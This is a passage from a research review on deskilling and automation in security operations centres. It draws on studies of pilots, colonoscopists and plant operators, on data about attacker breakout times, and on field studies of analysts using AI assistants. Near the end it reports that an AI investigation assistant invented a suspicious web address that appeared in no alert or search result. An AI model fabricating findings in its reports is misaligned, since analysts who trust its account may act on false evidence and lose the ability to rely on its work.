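Gan and Gan chose their figure of 15% skill loss per period for illustration. Other researchers have measured skill loss in laboratory volunteers, pilots and doctors, but none of the studies described here tested incident responders. Some studied people who had stopped using a skill completely, like a responder who has not handled a serious intrusion for a year. Others studied people who kept working while automation did part of the job, like an analyst with an AI assistant.

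### Loss after a period without practice

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 189 results from 53 articles on people who had learned a task and then stopped using it. In most of the experiments, researchers trained a group to a set standard, tested it at once, and tested it again after a gap with no practice. Arthur and colleagues expressed each change as

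*d* = (average score after the gap − average score straight after training) / standard deviation of the scores

A negative *d* means a loss, and *d* is a different measure from the sensitivity index *d'* in Gan and Gan's model. The main analysis used 178 of the results.

| Time without practice | Number of results | Average *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | 0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
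| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

The losses are large, but they do not grow steadily with time. Each row pools different people doing different tasks, so the table cannot be read as a forgetting curve, and Arthur and colleagues found their data too uneven to fit one. Half of the results come from gaps in practice of a week or less, and only three come from gaps of more than a year. About 88% of all the results come from laboratory studies.

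If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of −1.27 means that after more than a year, the average person scored below about 90% of the group's scores from straight after training. *d* gives a person's position within a group and cannot show what percentage of a skill is left. Arthur and colleagues, using a slightly larger figure of −1.4, wrote that people performed "at less than 92% of their performance level", which wrongly suggests a loss of only 8%.

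People lost more skill on cognitive tasks, which involve perception, mental operations, problem solving and decisions, than on physical tasks. The average *d* was −1.15 for cognitive tasks and −0.75 for physical tasks. The reason for this difference is less certain. Some earlier researchers had expected cognitive skills to last longer, because people can rehearse them in their heads. Arthur and colleagues excluded studies with such rehearsal and predicted that, without it, physical skills would last longer. An analyst who regularly thinks through other companies' break-ins might therefore lose less skill than these figures suggest.

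Scoring may also explain part of the gap between the cognitive and physical results. Accuracy fell by 1.00 on average and speed by only 0.32, and researchers had scored 87% of the cognitive results for accuracy, compared with 72% of the physical ones. By a rough calculation, that imbalance alone would produce a gap of about 0.10, which leaves most of the observed 0.40 unexplained.

Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, first repeated the 1998 analysis on studies from the same era, but only for skills that involve movement. Accuracy fell by 0.13 within the first week, compared with 1.01 in the original analysis. Much of the early loss in the table may therefore have been forgotten knowledge. If so, incident response skills could fade quickly, because the work requires a great deal of knowledge and almost no movement.

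*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a review of 1,344 results from 457 reports, also covers only skills with a movement component. Accuracy declined by 0.08 standard deviations per month without practice. People lost half of what they had gained in training after about 6.5 months for accuracy and 13 months for speed. These estimates rest mostly on short gaps in practice, as only 14 of the 493 gaps in the review's main analysis lasted longer than a year.

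Estimates of skill loss may also be too low, because people relearn a skill during the test and researchers often report only an average over many attempts. Tatel points out that an average over ten golf putts can hide a bad first one. The first attempt matters a good deal in an intrusion, since a responder who wipes the wrong machine cannot get the evidence back.

Tatel found that accuracy lasted longer when people had occasional chances to perform the task, even if only in an earlier test. People also retained real-world tasks better than laboratory ones, and complex tasks better than simple ones. The real-world tasks were also more complex, so it is unclear which of the two made the difference. Vlasblom and colleagues (2020), whom Gan and Gan cite, likewise found that retention in safety-critical professions depends on initial training, practice or refreshers, and task complexity. But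 people can still lose much of their skill at a real-world task. In one study that Tatel cites, only 5% of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after they were certified.

The 2025 review's figure of 6.5 months for skill to halve allows a rough guess at the length of a "period" in Gan and Gan's model. At a loss of 15% per period, skill halves in about 4.3 periods, so each period would last six to seven weeks. The best-equipped organisation needed five periods of rebuilding to raise detection from 21.5% to 62.6%, which would take between seven and eight months. The true period could be much shorter or longer, because this estimate applies a figure for movement skills to mental work and treats the model's capability as if it were a test score. Still, it suggests that rebuilding would take months, while an intruder may need only days.

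### Pilots flying without the automation

Airline pilots are a closer match for analysts with an AI assistant than trainees who stop practising, because pilots keep working while automation does most of the flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours each, in a simulator and switched off parts of the automation.

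The 16 pilots could still handle the aircraft. During the arrival, without the autopilot or the display that shows a pilot how to steer, they went off course on one of 48 assignments. They strayed more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude on five of 48, compared with one of 48 on autopilot, and automation had no statistically significant effect in this phase. Yet only two of the 16 said they even sometimes practised flying this way. Decades earlier, Mengelkoch and colleagues found a similar pattern in pilots who had not flown for four months. Their control of the aircraft held up well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight got much worse.

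Casner and colleagues found the same split. They took away the computer that handles navigation and asked the pilots to use radio beacons, which none of them had practised even occasionally. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly and 15 flew to it, so they had not forgotten how to work the equipment. They had more trouble checking the chart, working out where they were and deciding what came next. Four never set the final course printed on the chart, seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach by two miles or more, and three descended below the permitted minimum. Only one pilot completed the exercise without any such error.

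The researchers then disabled the warning system without telling the pilots and made instruments fail. With a faulty altimeter, all 16 pilots remarked on the problem, but only 11 visibly compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and 12 followed the faulty one away from their assigned altitude. With a faulty heading indicator, 15 noticed, 10 cross-checked and nine found the cause. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 recognised what had happened, but 15 also flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half set it off at least four times.

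About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Their minds were elsewhere 20% of the time with the autopilot on and 7% of the time when they flew with no help. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the automation lose the skill of following a flight. But with 16 volunteers, it is just as possible that less able pilots find it harder to concentrate. The study also tested each pilot only once, so it could not show that any of them had ever done better.

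Other simulator studies compared pilots with different amounts of recent practice. *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots shortly after a licence check they had all passed. The pilots flew an approach by hand with one engine out and a crosswind. The examiners considered 22% of them tolerable but notably weaker, so passing the check did not rule out weak manual flying. Recent manual flying significantly influenced performance, but long-term manual experience did not.

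*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared two groups of pilots with very different amounts of recent practice. The 27 long-haul captains had about 15,000 flight hours each but averaged only 3.4 landings in the previous month. The 30 short-haul first officers had about 3,400 hours each and averaged 16.6 landings. After the autopilot failed, seven captains and two first officers went outside the limits for keeping their licence. The airline had chosen nearly all the pilots at random, which avoids a sample made up of confident volunteers. But the captains were also 20 years older and flew a much heavier aircraft, so the difference may not be due to practice alone.

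*Flying the Needles* (2016) separates some of these factors in a test of 126 randomly selected pilots, covering captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet was the best predictor of performance, and long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice predicted performance significantly better than time since flight school or total experience. The long-haul and short-haul pilots may also differ in other ways, since they were not randomly assigned to their fleets. Still, the results suggest that years of service are a poor guide to how well a SOC's analysts could take over when automated defences fail.

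The pilots' opinions were a poor guide to their skill. Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes 30 airline pilots who thought they had kept a high degree of skill, yet flew all five test manoeuvres below the standard for an American airline licence. In Ebbatson's sample, however, 77% believed their skill had declined.

### Doctors working without the AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search a long stretch of mostly healthy bowel for a few small growths, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The task has something in common with sorting alerts, and Gan and Gan regard the evidence from colonoscopy as the closest to their own question.

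*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI software for colonoscopy. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), compared with about 184 expected at the earlier rate. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

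It is harder to establish whether the doctors had lost skill. The detection rate, the share of patients in whom a doctor finds an adenoma, also falls when fewer patients have one. The comparison was not randomised, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, therefore lists changes in the mix of patients, seasonal variation and other trends over time as possible explanations. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for several factors, and the odds of finding an adenoma after exposure to AI were still 0.69 times the earlier odds (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, nevertheless warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

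One expert in the Science Media Centre's collection of reactions raised the possibility that the doctors may also have been trying less hard. A doctor who will have the software for the next patient may look less carefully at this one. Whether the cause is effort or skill matters to an organisation planning for people to take over when a tool fails, because effort can return as soon as people learn of the failure, while lost skill takes time to rebuild.

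A Norwegian trial with a different design found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Among the six experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 mm was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. The odds of finding such a growth in the last phase were 0.93 times those in the first (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12).

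The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Their confidence intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, so a real but moderate loss would fit both. In Norway, that would mean a fall from the starting point of 28.3% to between 23% and 26%. The Norwegian measure also excludes growths under 5 mm, so it would miss any loss confined to small ones. The software was no longer available in the last phase of the Norwegian study, whereas the Polish doctors worked without it during a period when it was in routine use. If reduced effort explains the Polish result, one would expect roughly this difference between the two results.

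Individual results varied a lot. Of the six experienced Norwegian doctors, three finished with a lower rate than they started with and three with a higher one. The numbers per doctor are too small to show who really changed, but an organisation with one responder on call at night depends on that person's skill rather than the average.

In the same trial, a change in who did the work could be mistaken for a change in skill. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the overall detection rate without AI rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. But those with low detection rates did few examinations in the last phase, with one doing only 14. If every doctor had kept their original rate, this shift would still have raised the overall rate to 35.8%. When Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between doctors, the improvement almost disappeared. A SOC that compares its detection rates before and after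 buying an AI tool could also mistake a staffing change for a change in skill if its best analysts have taken over the difficult shifts.

### Skills that people never learn

All of these measurements concern people who already had the skill. To measure whether people fail to form a skill when they learn with AI, researchers have to follow beginners and ideally compare them with others who learn without it. Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran such an experiment with people learning a programming library (a set of ready-made code). According to Gan and Gan's summary, AI assistance can affect how much people learn, and the outcome depended on how they used the assistant. The experiment covered learning one new tool, so it does not show whether a junior analyst becomes a competent investigator after several years of working with AI.

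The less experienced doctors in Norway offer a second, weaker piece of evidence. Their detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software on. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last after the software was gone, because doctors would learn from what it pointed out. The improvement did not last, though the doctors did not become worse than they had been at the start. No group spent the same months practising without AI, so the trial cannot show whether the doctors would otherwise have improved. They may not have improved much, since the time since a doctor's first examination in the study had no significant effect on detection. Each had also done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, which is more experience than an analyst has who starts using an AI assistant on the first day of work.

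A manager who saw only the 39.5% would have thought that the juniors had overtaken the experienced doctors. Test results with the tool switched on cannot show that someone never developed the skill, and many SOCs may have no other results.

Beginners may not need routine work to build skill. Gan and Gan cite medical research in which deliberate practice on simulators taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. They add that organisations must check, task by task, whether exercises cover the range of cases that routine work would have provided.

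### The incident-response tasks most at risk

Incident response is mostly mental work that requires accuracy, and Arthur and colleagues found that skills of this kind fade faster. The results for pilots and doctors suggest that some parts of it are much more easily lost than others.

| Task in an incident | Closest task in the studies | Result without automation |
|---|---|---|
| Running a familiar search or disconnecting a known link | Tuning a radio beacon | 15 of 16 pilots did it correctly |
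| Noticing that something is wrong | Noticing a faulty instrument | 15 or 16 of 16 pilots, depending on the instrument |
| Checking a suspicion against a second source | Comparing it with a working instrument | 10 or 11 of 16 pilots |
| Finding the cause | Diagnosing the failure | 9 to 15 of 16 pilots |
| Following the attacker's path and deciding where to look next | Navigating without the computer | 1 of 16 pilots made no error |
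| Finding a real attack among harmless records | Finding growths in the bowel | Down 6 percentage points in Poland, no significant change in Norway |

Reconstructing the attacker's path is probably the task most at risk. A responder has no fixed list of steps and must keep a changing picture in mind, using each finding to decide which machine to examine next. The pilots had the most trouble with this kind of work, and an AI assistant does it when gathering evidence and writing up a finding. A responder may remember how to search the logs but not know what to search for, and a test of whether staff can operate their tools would not reveal this.

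Noticing a problem is probably harder in a SOC than the table suggests. The pilots knew they were in a simulator and had contradictory instrument readings, whereas an analyst may see only an empty alert queue when a defence fails silently.

Teams may lose less skill if the AI closes the routine alerts and people still investigate the difficult cases, because they keep practising diagnosis. Tatel's results suggest that even occasional practice helps. Such a team might lose its ability to sort alerts by hand long before its ability to investigate. The risk of losing skill is greater where the AI also investigates and people only approve its conclusions.

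But most of these studies retested people on the same task they had learned. A responder who returns to manual work after two years will find different software on the network and attackers using different methods. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 2.07 when the conditions of the later test differed from those of the training, compared with 0.94 when they were the same. The larger average comes from only four results, so its size is very uncertain, but it is plausible that people lose more skill when conditions change.

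Practice may not help much if it covers only familiar problems. Seven of the 16 pilots in the study by Casner and colleagues said their airline training at least sometimes included practice with puzzling instrument readings. They did no better than the others on any of the three failures. Casner and colleagues suspect that the training covered a few well-known faults and did not prepare pilots for unusual ones. Bainbridge saw much the same limit in simulators.

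## Experiments on sudden takeover and on decisions under stress

The pilots Casner and colleagues tested were already at the controls when their instruments failed. A responder woken by the water company at four in the morning is in a worse position, even with all their skills intact, because they first have to find out what the attacker has done, how the software reacted and which screens are still accurate.

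### Why a skilled person can fail in the first minutes

Experienced operators have a mental picture of the process they control. Bainbridge noted that it consists mainly of predictions and decisions they have already made, such as when a tank will be full and what they will do then, and contains few raw readings. This picture takes time to build, and operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act sooner must do so with very little information.

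In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied how automation affects situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on. They gave a navigation task to an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, and looked at how people coped when it failed. People with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much awareness they lost depended largely on how much control they had kept while the system worked. Endsley and Kiris thought the loss most likely came from a shift from active to passive processing, since people take in less when they only follow a machine's decisions than when they make their own.

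Interruptions cause a similar loss. In work such as plant monitoring and firefighting, recovering awareness largely means finding and absorbing what changed in the meantime (St John, 2006). This is harder during an intrusion, because the attacker hides some changes and keeps making new ones while the responder catches up. The responder may also have to read unfamiliar screens. Bainbridge warned that operators who are highly practised with computer-generated displays may have serious trouble if they lose them in an emergency. An analyst who has always worked from AI summaries would have the same trouble with raw logs.

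### Better routine work and worse recovery

Psychologists call the trade-off between routine performance and recovery the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation). Their main evidence is an earlier meta-analysis, by three of them and a fourth researcher, of 18 experiments from fields such as aviation and process control. Each compared at least two degrees of automation, from software that only highlights information to software that chooses an action and carries it out. In 14 of the 18, the participants were students.

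Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau:

*τ* = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

They adjusted this for ties. A tau of +1 means the measure rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means it fell with every increase. A negative tau therefore indicates a benefit for workload but a harm for the other measures in the table.

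| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 |

The evidence for the benefit is stronger than the evidence for the harm. Five of the nine experiments on breakdowns found that people did worse after more automation. The average of −0.34 had about a 3% probability of arising by chance, but the researchers counted only results in the direction they expected. Counting both directions doubles the probability to about 6%, just above the usual 5% limit. Tau gives only the direction of an effect, so these figures don't measure how much time a breakdown added or how many errors it caused.

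The researchers then looked at six experiments in which the automation went from analysing information to selecting actions. The trade-off was much stronger in these experiments, with a tau of +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for work after a breakdown. The second figure seems to come from only two of the six, because the others did not measure performance after a breakdown. If the pattern is real, a SOC would take on more risk by letting an AI choose which machines to disconnect than by letting it gather the evidence.

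*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes an older experiment with 30 people, which also suggests that people should keep doing part of the task themselves. Participants recovered less well from a failure if the machine had been carrying out the task for them. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), a review that includes cyber systems, describes an "automation conundrum" in which people become less aware and less likely to take over successfully as a system becomes more reliable.

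### Whether experts in real control rooms show the same effect

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect on licensed nuclear operating crews in a full-scale simulator. The crews followed realistic procedures with different degrees of computer support. With more automation, their situation awareness rose and they handled failures no worse. Jamieson and Skraaning cautioned designers about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

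In the same issue of the journal, Wickens and colleagues objected that the experiment had tested a failure of the plant's equipment rather than of the computer support. The support guided crews through tests of the plant's pressure relief system, and in the failure condition a valve did not close. The support kept working, so it may have helped the crews deal with the valve. Jamieson and Skraaning also measured awareness by whether operators knew which readings mattered, not whether they knew the current readings. They had no measure of routine performance, and with eight crews in each condition they could have missed a real difference. The operators' own ratings did show more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation.

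Both kinds of failure could happen at the water company. If the AI detects the intruder and keeps reporting accurately, the analyst is in much the same position as the nuclear crews, and more automation may well help. But if the AI misses a zero-day exploit, the support itself has failed, and the nuclear experiment offers little reassurance.

Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody has settled how far the effect applies to real work. Jamieson and Skraaning go further and doubt that experiments can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because studying the parts of such a system does not show how the whole will behave. If they are right, organisations have a reason to test their own teams instead of relying on either side's averages. Although some evidence from experts contradicts the laboratory results, Balfe's *Impact of Automation* confirmed some of them with expert participants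 in a complex simulation with three realistic levels of automation.

Better design may also reduce the harm. According to a presentation on a NASA training site, transparent automation, which lets people see what it is doing, supports situation awareness and lessens the effect of a failure while keeping the benefits of automation. For example, a SOC assistant could list the machines whose records it could not read. The water company's remote-access appliance would then appear on the list every night, although an analyst may stop noticing an entry that is always there.

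### Relying on an aid that is wrong

Psychologists divide mistakes caused by automation bias into errors of omission, such as overlooking an intruder because no alert appeared, and errors of commission, such as disconnecting a healthy server on the software's advice. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on both in 2010 and found that both experts and novices make them. They attributed these errors to how people distribute their attention and, as Siddique points out, not to mere carelessness.

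Siddique also cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, who are closer to security analysts than students are. On tasks the AI could not do well, consultants with AI assistance performed 19 percentage points worse than those without it. A zero-day investigation may be such a task, and analysts cannot always tell in advance which tasks the AI will do badly.

Many companies respond by requiring a person to approve what the AI proposes. Bainbridge argued that a computer that has all the rules can decide faster than a person and weigh more factors, so a person cannot check in real time whether it followed the rules correctly and can only judge whether the decision looks acceptable. She also noted that the old practice of making operators write down readings fails to keep them attentive, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Clicking "approve"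 probably takes even less attention than copying numbers.

Checking everything thoroughly also takes time and effort. Bainbridge cited a study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer help, because the operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer was extra work. Siddique estimates, without having measured it, that engineers who start from an AI's analysis spend 60 to 70% of their effort verifying it. At that rate, an analyst with ten minutes to investigate would have only three or four to look for what the AI missed.

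### Decisions under stress, and recognising a pattern

Bainbridge pointed out that an operator who takes over from a failed system needs a lighter workload than usual as well as skill, but an emergency tends to bring a heavier one. She cited a preliminary study by Ekkers and colleagues in which operators reported more stress and poorer health where the process changed fast and they often had to take actions that the interface did not allow directly, as in an intrusion. They reported less stress and better health where the information was coherent and the process easy to control. However, the study concerned ordinary working conditions, and a correlation between self-reports cannot show how much worse someone diagnoses a problem in a crisis. A responder who has just woken up also has to overcome sleep inertia, the grogginess that slows thinking for some minutes after waking.

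Experienced people often manage under such pressure because they do not work through every option. The psychologist Gary Klein, who interviewed fire commanders in the 1980s, found that they usually recognised a fire as a familiar type and immediately thought of a suitable action. They imagined how it would play out and took it unless they saw a problem. An incident responder who has dealt with fifty break-ins can probably handle the next one in the same way.

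Against an attack nobody has seen before, this kind of recognition helps with some steps and can mislead on others. The water company's intruder gets in by a new method, but the later steps, such as collecting passwords and moving to another machine, are familiar to any experienced responder. An expert who recognises those steps can start containing the attack without understanding how the intruder got in. But if the new method looks like an ordinary stolen password, a responder may reset the password and stop investigating, leaving the attacker in control of the appliance.

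Bainbridge, citing research by Duncan, noted that training people to recognise faults is not enough to prepare them to deal with unknown faults or choose a response. She recommended simulating rare events that the trainer knows about and the trainee does not. Written procedures cannot replace this training, because they cannot cover every possibility and somebody has to fill the gaps. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their judgement. A SOC that trains analysts mainly to run playbooks does much the same.

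Bainbridge thought that operators could "buy time" when faults develop fairly quickly by using responses they had practised until they were automatic. This requires frequent practice on a realistic simulator and enough knowledge of the possible failures to be sure that the responses cover every category. Covering every category looks impossible for zero-days if the categories are types of exploit. It is easier if the categories are the places an intruder can go next, because an engineer can practise cutting the link to the pumps without knowing how an intruder might reach it.

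### How fast intruders spread

Security companies measure an intruder's speed by breakout time, which is how long the intruder takes to move from the first compromised system to others. CrowdStrike (2026), an American security company, reports in its *Global Threat Report* that criminal intrusions in 2025 had an average breakout time of 29 minutes. The company calls this 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion the attackers began copying data out within four minutes of entry. In its *Threat Hunting Report* of August 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) describes criminals who stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account.

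CrowdStrike sells automated defences, and its figures come from cases its own staff observed. The average covers criminals, who generally gain from speed, but not spies, who may prefer to stay hidden. A few slow intruders can raise an average a lot, so the typical criminal may need less than 29 minutes.

Criminals who specialise in breaking in often pass their access to a second group, which then steals data or demands a ransom. Google Cloud reported that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. It fell because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. The second group can then start work at once, but the figure does not measure when it does so or how long it takes to cause harm.

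Defenders also have less time to prepare. In CrowdStrike's data for the first half of 2026, 88% of attacks on flaws with published demonstration code came within 48 hours of the code's publication. Google Cloud estimates that attackers start exploiting a flaw, on average, seven days before its fix is released. A team facing such an attack cannot count on installing a fix during the first hours.

### A time budget for the first half-hour

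An intruder's clock starts at entry, but the defenders' clock starts only when they have some sign of the attack. People can prevent the first spread only if

*delay before the first sign* + *response time* < *breakout time*

People respond by noticing the alarm, handing over to whoever will deal with it, understanding the situation, deciding and acting. Published times for these steps are scarce. Hacklido's *The 29-Minute Breakout* (2026) mentions an industry target of one minute to detect an attack, ten to investigate it and sixty to repair the damage, and calls that target obsolete. Good teams aim for this target, and many teams may be slower.

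The sums below are illustrations, not measurements. The one minute for noticing and the ten minutes for understanding come from the industry target, and 15 to 30 minutes of the longest handover come from Bainbridge's plant operators. All other entries are assumptions.

| Step | Analyst on duty, allowed to disconnect on an alarm | Analyst on duty, who investigates first | Responder called at home |
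|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the alarm | 1 min | 1 min | 1 min |
| Handover | 0 min | 0 min | 25–40 min |
| Understanding | 2 min | 10 min | 10 min |
| Deciding | 0 min | 2 min | 10 min |
| Acting | 2 min | 2 min | 5 min |
| Total | 5 min | 15 min | 51–66 min |

If the alarm sounds at the moment of entry, both analysts on duty would be faster than the average breakout time of 29 minutes. The responder at home would be too slow even for the 2024 average of about 48 minutes. None of the three could stop an intruder who spreads in 27 seconds, and the fastest would take about as long as the quickest data thefts.

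The margins in the table hold only if the analyst already has an up-to-date picture of the network. The analyst who investigates first has 14 minutes to spare. If that analyst has spent the night watching software close alerts and needs 15 minutes to catch up, the total rises to 30 minutes and the intruder has already spread. On these numbers, an analyst who has lost no skill can still respond too late because they have not been following what is happening on the network.

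A late alarm has the same effect. The analyst who investigates first can still act in time if the alarm comes within 14 minutes of entry, and the one who is allowed to disconnect immediately can do so if it comes within 24. The water company's appliance keeps no useful records, so the first alarm comes only when the intruder reaches another machine. By then the breakout has happened, and even an instant response could only limit further spread.

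Two kinds of override can fit into the first half-hour. An analyst can stop or reverse the defence tool's actions, and an engineer can isolate the pumps if somebody planned the disconnection beforehand and gave the night shift authority to use it. The other kinds take longer. Ten minutes of investigation may show that an attack is under way, but not which machines the intruder has touched, so unaided diagnosis will usually continue long after the breakout, and rebuilding has to wait for that diagnosis.

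Once an engineer has isolated the pumps, the attacker's breakout time no longer matters much, but the operators have to start running the pumps by hand before the water in the tanks runs low or its quality suffers. They may still need Bainbridge's 15 to 30 minutes to learn what the pumps are doing.

### Whether people are too slow to matter

Google Cloud (2026), in an article for public-sector readers, concludes from the 22-second hand-off that sorting alerts at human speed is "obsolete". This is hard to dispute for the fastest attacks, and it matches Bainbridge's view of the fastest plant failures. The volume of events adds to the problem. CrowdStrike found that the number of suspicious events set off by AI agents was growing 2.5 times as fast as the number set off by people, and staff have to investigate both.

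However, if the software does not recognise the zero-day intrusion, it will not contain it in 22 seconds or in 29 minutes. There may then be no human or automatic response while the intrusion first spreads, in which case the outcome depends on what happens afterwards.

The median intruder in Google Cloud's investigations went undetected for 14 days, about 700 times CrowdStrike's average breakout time. The two figures come from different sets of cases, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters. In an intrusion that long, a company gains little by cutting its response from 60 minutes to 15, and much more by finding the intruder a week earlier. In 52% of the 2025 investigations, the organisation itself found the first evidence, up from 43% the year before, though Google Cloud does not separate what staff noticed from what their tools flagged.

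Attacks also usually continue after a breakout. Ransomware groups now target backups and the systems that manage user accounts, so that victims cannot recover without paying. A responder who arrives an hour late may still be able to disconnect the backups before the attackers reach them. Google Cloud advises companies to treat even routine malware alerts as urgent, because they may be the only warning before the second group begins.

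People responding to espionage may have months to think, but the evidence they need may have been deleted. Google Cloud describes a backdoor called BRICKSTORM that runs on network appliances, often survives reboots and standard clean-up work, and has stayed in some networks for nearly 400 days. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. If their experts discover such a backdoor in the thirteenth month, they have no record of how the intruder got in or what happened during the first ten months.

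## Studies of security analysts who work with AI

The experiments described so far tested students, pilots, doctors and plant operators. Since 2023, researchers have recorded how security analysts use AI in working SOCs, and several groups have tested analysts and AI agents on staged attacks.

### What analysts asked a chat assistant

The largest record comes from eSentire, a company that monitors other companies' networks for attacks. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, analysed 3,090 queries that 45 eSentire analysts sent to the language model GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. In 31% of the queries, analysts sought help with commands, typically by pasting one in and asking what it did. Another 22% concerned the wording of reports and messages, and 11% concerned code. Analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of the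 queries. Singh, Tariq and colleagues conclude that analysts mostly want help understanding the evidence and keep the decision for themselves.

However, the analysts had little chance to hand decisions over to GPT-4. It had no access to the company's security systems, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data, so they often could not have shown it the evidence needed for a verdict. The 4% is therefore a poor guide to how much they would leave to a tool that can read the logs itself.

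Analysts varied widely in how much they relied on the model. One sent about 600 queries, while 34 of the 45 made little use of it. Some stopped after a wrong answer or a refusal, and others carried on despite errors. The study did not measure whether analysts checked the answers, worked faster or learned from using the model. The most common type of question does not show whether they learned, because an analyst who asks what a command does may remember the answer or may ask again next time.

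### Analysts who review an AI investigation

A newer kind of assistant does the investigation itself. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies one such assistant, an AI "Companion". Two doctoral students built it for a university's SOC, where they worked as junior analysts during 14 months of fieldwork. The Companion searches the logs, looks up suspicious addresses, identifies the device and its owner, and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. It cannot change anything on the network, and a person has to close each ticket (the record of one alert). Six analysts, all with at least six months' experience, used it on 108 tickets in the last months of the study.

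The analysts reused some or all of the text in the tool's draft on 91% of tickets but kept its verdict on only 67%. Banstola, Irving and colleagues take this as a sign that the analysts did not trust the tool blindly.

| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst closed as uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 |
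| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 |

The analysts made the verdict less serious on 34 tickets and more serious on two. They accepted every benign verdict. All 38 may have been correct, since most alerts are harmless, but nobody independently re-examined the tickets. The study also has no example of an analyst catching an attack that the Companion had dismissed, which is what people would have to do in a silent failure.

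Many of the changes relied on knowledge the Companion did not have. Fifteen of the 26 uncertain tickets that analysts closed as benign involved the same kind of alert, about a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students at the university often set up such connections. This local knowledge saves a great deal of work, but it might also lead analysts to dismiss an alert about an intruder using the same service.

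Analysts rarely questioned the Companion during an investigation. On 91 of the 108 tickets, they sent it no further message after the opening request. In one case it invented a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from. Analysts had barely used the Companion until it began attaching screenshots of its sources, which let them check a finding without repeating the search. However, screenshots do not reveal searches that the Companion never ran.

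By the last four weeks, analysts were using the Companion on 47.9% of the SOC's tickets. One of them said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." When it was offline for maintenance, three analysts asked when it would be back. The SOC did not record when analysts started work on tickets they handled by hand, so those periods can't be used to measure how well they worked without it. The three heaviest users thought the Companion saved them time, and one said it left more time to analyse each case in depth. If analysts use the time that way, they may get more practice at difficult investigations while doing fewer routine searches.

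### New recruits and expert knowledge

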